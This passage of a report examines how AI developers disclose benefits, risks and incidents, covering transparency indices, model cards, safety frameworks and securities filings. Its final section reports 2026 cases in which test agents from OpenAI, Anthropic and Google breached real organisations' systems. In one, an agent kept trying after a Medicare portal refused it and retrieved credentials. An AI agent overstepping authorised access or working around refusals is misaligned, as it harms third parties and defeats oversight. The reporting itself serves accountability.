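All three reports are accurate, but only the one that combines benefits and harms shows readers both why to release the model and why it needs safeguards. It also lets them judge whether a particular safeguard is worthwhile. If a safeguard reduces the value by 1 but halves the chance of the loss, the expected value still rises from 4.9 to 6.45, so the developer should add it.

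The answer depends heavily on the estimates, though. If the chance of the loss is 2% instead of 1%, the expected value falls to −0.2. If the gain is 5 instead of 10, it falls to −0.05. It would be very hard to show that the chance of something that has never happened is 1% and not 2%, and a marketing department could easily double an estimate of benefits. A combined report should therefore give the range of plausible values for each number as well as the total.

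A company that made this bet on 69 separate releases would more likely than not suffer the loss at least once. The gains from the other releases would, on average, more than cover a purely financial loss, but there may be no later gains after a catastrophe from which the world can't recover.

The calculation also adds up gains and losses as if they all fell on the same person. Suppose the gain goes to the developer and its customers, while the loss would fall on people who have never used the model. The first group's expected value is +9.9 million dollars and the second group's is −5 million. The total is still +4.9 million, but the second group has no reason to accept the release. The first group could pay the second 5 million for bearing the risk and still expect to gain, but nothing in the calculation requires this. If the loss happened, that payment would cover only 1% of the 500 million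 dollars in damage. Because the total doesn't show how gains and losses are divided, a combined report also has to state who gains and who loses.

### The impact assessment card

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for a short, plain-language summary of the risks and benefits of one use of an AI system. The top of the card gives the system's name, its purpose and its risk level under the EU AI Act. The middle describes the benefits, the risks and the measures against them, and some technical details. The bottom lists the channels for reporting problems, the company's registered office and any certifications.

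The team began with 14 design patterns from earlier work, such as icons, charts and nutrition labels, and held three focus groups with 12 people in all. Each group mixed AI developers, compliance experts and ordinary people. The participants read a report on a hypothetical system that finds crime hotspots in CCTV footage, then designed their own cards.

Bogucka and colleagues tested the refined card online with 235 people, again from all three backgrounds. The members of the public matched the US population by age, sex and race. Participants wrote an email for or against a proposed AI system, using either the card or a full impact assessment report. People who had the card finished faster and wrote better emails, whatever their background. All three groups preferred the card, and members of the public preferred it most strongly.

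This is good evidence that a short document covering both benefits and harms can help people argue about a system. But the test didn't assess whether the information on a card was true, and a company could inflate the benefits on a card as easily as in a longer report. People might even find the inflated card easier to believe if it were well designed. But brevity may also reduce trust. Bogucka and colleagues cite an earlier study in which non-experts found short model cards easier to understand but trusted the AI slightly less.

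The card would also be hard to apply to a whole model. It describes one use, such as finding crime hotspots, where someone can list who benefits and who is at risk. A general-purpose model has too many uses for one card. A hospital or police force that adopts the model could fill in a card for its own use, but many of the dangers in a safety framework, such as theft of the model, aren't specific to any one customer's use.

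### Benefits and risks in state policy documents

Migineishvili and colleagues measured the balance between benefits and risks in a set of documents, but state governments, not AI developers, had commissioned them. They found that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI, and they analysed the 18 committee reports that existed. For each of nine areas, such as health, they gave a report 0 if it didn't mention benefits, 1 if it mentioned them in passing and 2 if it discussed them in substance. They scored risks the same way. Across all 18 reports, an area could score at most 36 for benefits and 36 for risks.

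Benefits scored higher than risks. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. No report mentioned a risk from AI in agriculture. In a statistical test on the paired scores, the probability of a difference this consistent arising by chance was below 0.0001.

The method may exaggerate the gap. Migineishvili and colleagues also found that the committees tended to describe risks in general terms, such as bias or misinformation, rather than area by area. A committee that wrote thoroughly about bias in general could still have scored low on risks in health or education. Benefits and risks also don't always need equal depth, since AI may do more good than harm in some areas.

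The study's sample contains no developer documents, so it doesn't show what developers do. The committees also had different aims from a company's safety staff. Eleven of the 18 reports were partly about economic growth and ten about improving government services, which would lead any author to dwell on benefits. Anthropic's February report leans heavily toward harms, with only four pages on benefits. Measuring the balance in developers' documents would require scoring their launch posts as well as their risk reports, and the two would probably give opposite results.

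### Should a risk report count benefits at all?

People who want developers to report benefits argue that caution can also do harm. If a developer holds back a model that could have helped find a treatment, some patients go without that treatment, and a regulator who had read only about the model's harms would think the delay hurt no one. Anthropic makes a similar argument about competition, saying that a company that paused alone would also lose its ability to do safety research.

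Sceptics answer that a company can use benefits to excuse any risk, since it estimates the benefits itself. In the worked example, raising the gain from 5 to 10 turned a bad bet into a good one. Thezvi grants that every decision ultimately comes down to weighing risks and benefits, but sees the formal determination as another step towards "not letting risks stop you". After the August report, thezvi added that Anthropic "cannot be objective" about whether its own work passes a cost-benefit test.

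The first group can reasonably reply that executives will weigh benefits whether or not they publish them, so leaving benefits out of the report only hides part of the reasoning. Thezvi, for example, could criticize Anthropic's case because Anthropic had published it.

Outside experts have reviewed Anthropic's claims about risks, but nobody appears to have reviewed its benefits sections in the same way. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with the changes it had discussed. Other outside experts have since examined Anthropic's claims about misalignment and weapons. Anthropic's policy doesn't specifically require a review of the benefits sections. Under the policy, external reviewers consider whether a report has enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, whether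 they disagree with its key claims, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. A reviewer could treat a claim about benefits as a key claim, but could also cover everything on this list without examining one.

Sceptics also doubt that more measurement would settle whether benefits outweigh harms. Migineishvili and colleagues describe a criticism that regulators who weigh risks in advance tend to assume people will adopt the technology anyway, and to miss the harms that are hardest to quantify, including those to marginalised groups. A developer that put a dollar figure on benefits could make this worse, because customers' savings are easier to count than a stranger's loss of privacy.

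The sceptics are right that Anthropic's benefit claims are too vague to justify a serious risk. So far the claims have not had to, because almost any real benefit would outweigh the risk if it is as low as Anthropic believes. In February, Anthropic wrote that the benefits part of its report might become "more load-bearing" if the risks rose. If it waits until then to decide how to measure benefits, it will choose the method when it already has a model it wants to release. It could avoid that by choosing the units and outside reviewers now, much as it sets capability thresholds before it tests a model.

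## How much do developers leave out of their published documents?

Many developers publish much less than Anthropic does about harms and benefits, and since 2023 several teams of researchers have tried to measure how much is missing. One team scored the most open frontier companies as leaving out about a fifth of what they should publish, while another scored most of the large ones as leaving out well over half. The scores differ largely because the teams looked for different things.

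### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

One of the few measurements that have been repeated over time is an index of how open companies are about their foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), its third and apparently still latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is an item of information about the company or its flagship model, and a company earns a point for each item it has published in enough detail.

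Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Ten concern risks and safeguards. For example, a company earns points for publishing the results of its risk tests when it releases the model, for naming outside testers, and for sharing the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. It also earns a point for publishing an assessment of the model's benefits.

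| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The average fell by 17 points between the last two editions, partly because the index changed. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team changed the indicators for the first time, adding new ones and making several others harder to meet. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney also entered for the first time, with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine companies averaged about 49.

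Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74% of those the team contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, and they each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Only 30% agreed in 2025. The team had to compile the reports on six companies itself, including Anthropic, which had written its own the year before. Anthropic's score fell by five points, though part of the drop may be simply because the company didn't submit its own report.

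Some companies withdrew information. AI21 Labs, one of the three top scorers, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Tougher indicators seem unlikely to explain all of these drops, since Amazon lost only two points under the same rules.

The companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. Most of the missing information is not about dangerous behaviour. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, a summary of the results, adds that the companies share little or nothing about the environmental or societal impact of their models. They tend to publish risk tests, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests,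 which matters because a model that has already seen the questions will look more capable than it is.

Every indicator is worth one point, so a company loses as much for not publishing its water use as for not publishing a risk evaluation. An average score of 41 therefore doesn't mean that companies conceal 59% of the harms they know about. The score also can't show whether a company left something out because it was embarrassing, commercially valuable or never measured.

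The five large companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, scored 95 and disclosed six items that no other company did. Its score shows that this much disclosure is possible, but its customers may demand more paperwork than chatbot users do, so competition won't necessarily push other companies to disclose as much.

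The index is also becoming outdated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 among the models covered, and their developers have since replaced all three.

### How far the score depends on the scorer

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) gave safety much more weight. Tests of a model's behaviour, such as how easily users can get around its safety training, make up 25% of their score. Severe or sensitive risks, such as weapons and child safety, make up another 20%. Their program searches the web for what a developer has published on each topic, and three language models then vote on whether the information is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than three dollars.

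xAI scored about 80% by this method, as did Microsoft and Anthropic, but it tied for last in the Transparency Index, with 14 points out of 100. Some of the difference may be real, because the index covered Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed the documentation for the later Grok 4.1. But the choice of topics probably matters more, because the Grok 4.1 documentation concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, which earn many points in the Atlas and few in the index. Readers need the list of topics behind each score to interpret it.

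The Atlas is more useful for finding which topics developers neglect. The 50 models lost the most points on deception tests, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety tests. Each topic was worth 4 points per model, or 200 in all, and developers missed 148 points (about 74%) on deception, 124 (about 62%) on hallucinations and 116 (about 58%) on child safety.

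Some of these gaps are harmless. The sample included vision models, and a model that labels photographs has little opportunity to deceive anyone. The points that developers did earn can also be misleading, because the language models judged how detailed a passage was, not whether the test it described was any good. A developer could get full marks for a detailed account of a test that every model passes.

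### Published safety results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, used a narrower measure in China. It counted published disclosures that gave a specific safety result for a named model, on anything from toxic output or privacy to dangerous capabilities. It did not count general assurances about safety training or testing. The Indian Express reports that the firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek.

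Only 31 of the 857 releases (3.6%) had such a result, and nine had one by launch day. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813. The other 13 presumably had a disclosure that didn't meet the definition.

These figures are hard to interpret because they count minor versions the same as flagships. The nine companies released about 95 models each, so many of the 857 must be minor versions. SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for US developers, who publish cards for some of their major releases but might also score poorly if someone counted every version. A second finding doesn't depend on how minor versions are counted. SemiAnalysis reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. Leading US companies publish tests in these areas for at least some of their flagships.

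Companies may have tested their models without publishing the results, as SemiAnalysis acknowledged, and other Chinese organisations have tested some of them. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the work of CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese state. In July 2025, CAICT released ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium and four as lower. But it anonymises most of the results it reports, so a customer often can't tell which model did badly.

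In other cases the developer could easily have run the test. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, noted that the Chinese company Z.ai had reported no results on agent security for its model GLM-5.2. Agent security includes how well an agent resists hijacking by instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email, calendar event or document. CAISI then tested the model's agent security with 31 attacks that were already public. Z.ai could presumably have done the same, so the missing result fits the definition of under-reporting whether or not the company had run a private test.

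The gap for agents also exists outside China. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 AI agents, found that only four had system cards of their own. The others may run on models that have cards, but a model's card doesn't necessarily cover what can go wrong once a company connects the model to a browser, a mailbox and a payment account.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

The largest count covers Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model, from students to companies like Meta. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) downloaded every model card on the site in July 2024 and found 461,181 cards for 765,973 models, so about 40% had no card. They then searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics.

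| Model cards | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| All cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| With a section on risks or limitations | 64,116 | 13.9% |
| With something of substance in that section | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| With text not copied from another card | 2,672 | 0.6% |

About 85% of the risk sections had no substance. In 52,983 of them, the developer had left the site's default template unfilled. Most of the others referred the reader to another model's card. A researcher who only checked whether a card had a risk section would have counted all of these as disclosures.

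Many of the 9,668 substantive cards would still help nobody. Rao and colleagues quote warnings such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion", which apply to every language model. Other developers named the particular languages, image defects or emotions that their models handle badly. The keyword search may have missed developers who put a warning elsewhere in the card, so the true share with useful information could be somewhat higher than 2%.

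The share of cards with substantive information about risks seems to have fallen sharply since 2022. In an earlier snapshot of 32,111 cards, it was between 13% and 16%, depending on which of the paper's two figures for the number of cards with a risk section is used. The number of such substantive cards roughly doubled over the same period, but the total number of cards grew fourteenfold. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are adaptations of well-known ones, and that their developers reuse the original's risk section. Someone who spends an afternoon adapting a large company's model may feel that the company has already covered the risks, though the adaptation may have introduced new ones.

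The 2% figure is very weak evidence about large AI laboratories, because it counts an amateur's model with ten downloads as much as one with ten million, and because developers such as Anthropic publish the cards for their flagship models on their own sites. A count weighted by downloads would better measure what users can find out about the models they use.

The choice of cards can greatly change the answer. Mamirov and colleagues also examined 100 Hugging Face cards, chosen to cover a range of model types, sizes and uses, and found that about 65% had something on safety evaluation. That is more than four times the share of cards with any risk section in the full collection. But they agree with Rao and colleagues about the quality. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, usually in detail, while safety, bias and limitations often got only a mention.

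### The harms developers name and the harms that happen

Rao and colleagues also compared the risks in the cards with two other lists. The MIT Risk Repository collects 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile from news reports, contained 869 incidents in January 2025. A language model sorted the entries from the cards and the incident database into seven categories three times, and the team kept only the categories it chose at least twice for each entry. On a sample of 50 risks from the cards, the model agreed with human sorters 84% of the time.

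The table combines the two largest categories, technical failures and bias. The researchers' figure for these is the remainder after the other five.

| Kind of harm | Developers' cards | Researchers' frameworks | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failures; bias and toxic content | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use, including fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
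| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance on AI and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers concentrated on problems they can see while building a model, such as wrong answers, biased outputs and texts too long for the model to process. These concerns are well founded, since technical failures and bias account for about half of the incidents. But developers paid far less attention to deliberate misuse by others. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence another 7%. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. The closest warning that Rao and colleagues cite from a card is that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which readers could easily mistake for a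 description of a benefit.

Developers' coverage of misinformation (10%) was closer to the incident record than researchers' (6%). Between 2022 and 2024, however, misinformation's share of the distinct risks in the cards fell by about two thirds, while malicious use's share rose fourfold from a very low level.

The incident column is an imperfect standard. Journalists are more likely to report a deepfake of a politician than a slow loss of jobs, and Rao and colleagues think researchers are right to anticipate slow harms like job loss. The database also leaves out incidents that nobody reported, and it covers systems quite unlike the models on Hugging Face, such as a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers.

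The developers' column is also distorted. Rao and colleagues counted 37,401 mentions of risks for this comparison, including copies, so a popular card's warning about bias counts again each time somebody reuses the text. Each column also adds up to 100%, so when a developer writes at length about bias, fraud's share falls even if the developer hasn't ignored fraud. Fraud is also hardly a risk for many models, such as one that sorts medical images.

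These problems make the exact size of the gap between 4% and 22% unreliable, but a gap probably remains. A model that produces realistic faces can obviously be used for impersonation, and its developer needs no special data or expertise to say so. It is hard to predict how often fraud will happen because that depends on other people's choices, but developers only have to name the risk in the card.

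### Harms outside the safety frameworks

A harm that a large developer leaves out of its safety framework may never get a threshold or a regular test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, if the company didn't mention the subject, to 100%, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

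Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The standard was deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that a young industry may naturally do badly on it. They also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could do far better by copying each other's practices.

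The median would probably be lower if the sample included companies with no framework. Six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, had promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish one but had not done so. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one. The results are also partly out of date, since Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework that ranked third, from the Emirati company G42.

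Other evaluators ranked some of the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework made firmer promises. Evaluators who also counted published research and model cards put Google DeepMind ahead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), one of these broader assessments, found most of the industry "far behind on basic transparency".

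A developer may do less than its framework promises, or more than a sparse framework describes. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. An earlier draft of that framework had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4's cyber results exceeded them, and the final version, published in August 2025, no longer included them. Readers could therefore no longer hold the model to those thresholds, though the order of events doesn't prove that xAI removed them because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

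Most of the 12 companies monitor between two and four kinds of danger, and few explain why they exclude the rest. Cohere explains that it excludes nuclear and radiological weapons and models that act or copy themselves autonomously because it considers the research on these dangers immature and lacking clear theories of how the harm would happen. That fairly describes some of the research. But nearly every company scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, so if each waits for mature evidence, it isn't clear who will produce it.

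OpenAI has given the fullest public reasons for leaving a harm out. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had a graded scale for persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI removed the scale in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that month, in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The Future of Being Human's preprint *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, which its author rewrote from a version drafted with Anthropic's Fable 5, also describes OpenAI's reasons. According to the preprint, OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit a framework for preventing specific severe harms, and that it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

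Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible way for AI to cause severe harm;
- tests can measure the relevant ability;
- the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars;
- nobody could have caused the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021;
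- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing these criteria, but point out that it does not explain which of them the excluded harms fail.

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026, when it published a second framework to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three levels of danger each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It sets none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI's reason is that monitoring a model after release may catch influence campaigns better than testing it beforehand. This is plausible, because a campaign depends on accounts, audiences and repetition, which a laboratory test can't easily reproduce. That explains why OpenAI has no test, but the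 company could still set a threshold, for instance by committing in advance to act when it finds a certain number of campaigns or victims.

The preprint reports a similar pattern across documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The companies describe harmful manipulation where the law requires it, but most leave it out of the frameworks they design themselves, although Google DeepMind does set a threshold for it. The author argues that companies tend to keep a risk in their own frameworks if it is measurable, severe and easy to audit, and if managing it doesn't put them at a disadvantage to competitors. OpenAI openly states the first two conditions. The condition about competitors is harder to establish from published documents because companies are unlikely to give it as a reason.

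The severity condition excludes most of the harm in the incident database. Suppose scammers use a model to steal 2,000 dollars from each of a million people. The total, 2 billion dollars, is about a hundredth of the loss needed to meet the condition in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The newer framework mentions a much lower level, more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars in losses, but only for losses from a single incident, and a million separate thefts may not count as one. The main frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set no thresholds for bias, breaches of privacy or environmental damage.

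OpenAI replies that it sets a high bar so that the worst dangers get the attention they deserve, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. Halting development over every biased answer would make no sense. Developers also report tests for some of these harms elsewhere, as OpenAI's card for GPT-5 does for deception and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users. But without a threshold, a company hasn't promised any particular response if the results get worse, and it can drop the test from its next card without breaking its framework's commitments.

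## Are harmful incidents disclosed, and how soon?

Once an AI system has harmed someone, outsiders can look for the incident in the company's documents, whereas companies and their critics can argue for years about how likely a future harm is. The documents are easiest to search for companies listed on a US stock exchange, which must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and can face legal action if those reports mislead investors.

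### AI incidents in securities filings

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked company filings for 307 AI incidents at 21 listed US companies and found that the companies had disclosed only seven. Their paper, *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, appeared in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* in October. They took the incidents from the AI Incident Database, the collection of news reports that Rao and colleagues compared with model cards. Of its 1,389 incidents dated between 2019 and 2026, they kept those they could confidently link to a listed US company. For each incident, they searched twelve months of the company's annual and quarterly reports and its Forms 8-K, which announce major events between those reports. They classed each incident by the most specific disclosure they found.

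| Class of disclosure | What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-specific | Enough facts to identify the event | 4 | 1.3% |
| Legal consequence | A related lawsuit, investigation or settlement, without a clear description of the event | 3 | 1.0% |
| Generic risk language | A passage on the same kind of technology or harm, but not on the event | 278 | 90.6% |
| None found | Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

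Many of the 278 generic passages have little to do with the incident. A passage qualified if it mentioned either the kind of technology or the kind of harm. For example, if a chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm, a warning that chatbots might infringe copyright would have qualified. Only 84 incidents had a passage that matched both the technology and the harm.

The seven disclosed cases mostly involved large losses or legal trouble. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing its business of buying and selling homes by algorithm. General Motors, which had three of the seven cases, reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its driverless-car business. Meta's two cases and Tesla's one appeared in the filings as legal proceedings or possible liabilities. Alphabet had the most incidents in the sample, 86, but disclosed none of them. Companies also disclosed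 none of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made an error.

The exact count is slightly uncertain because a second coder disagreed with all three "legal consequence" classifications, so Chincholikar and Chawla put the true number between five and seven. To check whether their keyword search had missed any disclosures, they also read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found none. With a sample of that size, the search could still have missed disclosures for up to about 7% of incidents, or some twenty, but even then the companies would have disclosed fewer than one in ten.

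These figures don't show that companies broke the law. Securities law requires companies to disclose what is "material", meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold shares. A chatbot's false answer can badly hurt the person who relies on it without affecting the value of a company as large as Alphabet. Chincholikar and Chawla make this point, and add that filings were never meant to be a register of incidents. In 22 of the 307 cases, the company had only hosted someone else's content or had no clear role. Every incident in the sample had already been in the news, so the study can't show how many incidents companies keep secret.

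An incident can be material without causing a large financial loss. In May 2026, CB Financial Services filed a Form 8-K because a subsidiary had exposed customers' data through an unauthorised AI tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Confronting What Lurks in the Shadows*. The company expected no material effect on its finances but considered the event material because of the amount and sensitivity of the data. It could report the event under the SEC's rule for cybersecurity incidents, which sets a four-day deadline. No such rule exists for AI incidents in general. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, OReilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define which AI incidents are material, though this would still leave out harms that investors have no reason to care about.

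A company that doesn't have to report each event might still warn investors about that kind of event. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested this with a larger sample in *Whose Risks Count?*. They used language models to sort incidents and the risk sections of filings into the same 24 types of risk, and the models' choices closely matched a human coder's. They then examined 1,901 incidents for which the company had filed reports before and after the incident.

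In half of these cases, the company did not warn of that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular report. In about 45%, it had warned beforehand, and in most of the few remaining cases it warned only afterwards. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

The result depends partly on how finely one divides the risks. The share without any warning is 50% with 24 risk types, 42% with seven broad categories, and 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts. But the matching was lenient toward companies, because almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

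The type of harm made a much larger difference. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. In one case of harm to society, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The 2% figure is evidence that harms spread over many people don't reliably cost the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost customers, since no single victim is in a good position to sue. That weakens one argument for limiting disclosure to what matters to investors, which is that harm to others eventually costs the company money. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies should either have to report their effects on other people as well ("double materiality") or face public authorities that can make such harms expensive.

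### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in the period Chincholikar and Chawla studied, so their incidents are not in the sample. Most of what the public knows about those incidents comes from the companies' own announcements and from the organisations their agents broke into. The table lists the main cases from 2026 in which a developer's agents reached other people's systems. A dash marks a date or fact that the sources below don't give.

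| Developer and target | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected learned | When the public learned | Who went public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | — | — | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Google (Gemini): three companies | May | — | — | — | — |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal, Australia | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | By August 12 | September 10, by email | September 24 | Australian government |
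| OpenAI: three other Australian sites | June | Mid-August | September | September | Australian government |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 16, without OpenAI's help | July 16 | Hugging Face |
| Meta: target not named | — | — | — | After OpenAI's admission in July | — |
| OpenAI: US government sites, including SEC.gov | — | — | — | September | — |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage of it. Four days after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents were looking for answers to cybersecurity exercises. SC Media's *Defend AI together, or fail alone* counts 17,600 actions over four and a half days, so its count may include activity outside the dates in the table.

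Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic had misconfigured its tests as far back as April. The agents reached a production database, and one of them made a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, according to SC Media.

There is much less evidence on Google and Meta. BZH, a Ukrainian news site, reports that Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May, but gives no source. It calls this the first known case of its kind, which is doubtful if Anthropic's breaches began in April. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* mentions Meta in half a sentence. Neither account gives enough detail to show whether the developer reported promptly.

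OpenAI's cases also vary in seriousness. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the company's description of what happened at each Australian site. At a Victorian health agency, the agents used an access key that someone had left exposed. At the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, they got internal settings and logs through a public tool. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried to get around the access controls and failed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in the US, the agents took public information from the SEC's website and posted it elsewhere online, and that OpenAI found no evidence that they had entered accounts or obtained non-public data.

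By September 18, OpenAI had disclosed six further incidents outside Australia, and by October 10 it had notified Australia about a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Anthropic told the inquiry that it had reviewed its records and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems.

Hugging Face noticed the attack itself, but Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, seems not to have noticed its breach until OpenAI emailed it. OpenAI had found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search its old records. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the Medicare breach might still be unknown. A developer that has reported no incidents may have had none, or may not have looked as hard as OpenAI eventually did. So if one company reports more incidents than another, that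 is poor evidence that its agents behave worse.

### Where the 97 days went in the Medicare case

In June, OpenAI asked an experimental model to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model had fewer safeguards than the versions OpenAI sells. After it failed to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare, it tried the Medicare statistics portal and found a way to make the server carry out its commands. It retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

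Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of messages that the Australian government released in November. The table breaks down the delay in Australian time.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | June 19 – August 12 | 54 | 56% |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | August 12 – September 10 | 29 | 30% |
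| Australia had the email but the public didn't know | September 10 – September 24 | 14 | 14% |
| Total | June 19 – September 24 | 97 | 100% |

The first stage is a delay in detection, and the other two are delays in disclosure. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach "by" August 12, so the team may have found it somewhat earlier. If so, detection took less than 54 days and OpenAI waited more than 29 days to tell anyone.

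OpenAI couldn't report an incident it didn't know about, but a slow search can still lead to under-reporting if the company could readily have searched sooner. It would have been hard to find one bad run by hand among the billions of training and test runs in its review, but the evidence was in OpenAI's own records, and this run should have stood out. BZH, citing Reuters, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had clearly refused the agent and the agent kept looking for a way around. A company that gives an experimental model internet access and fewer safeguards than usual could reasonably set up an alarm for an agent that keeps trying after a refusal.

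The 29-day gap is harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) adds that the company wanted to give the agencies a detailed account after its investigation, but it now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A developer does have some reason to check first, since a false alarm could make an agency shut down a service unnecessarily.

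But the extra time didn't make the notice accurate. In its September 10 email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. An agency that believed this had less reason to change its passwords. Less than three weeks later, the company said the model had retrieved credentials, as The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reports.

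The flaw in the portal also remained while OpenAI investigated. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on September 15, five days after the email, and took the portal offline that evening. If OpenAI had sent a rough warning in mid-August and Services Australia had responded as quickly, the flaw would have been closed almost a month earlier. Nobody has reported that anyone else used the flaw in that time, but OpenAI could not be sure that nobody would.

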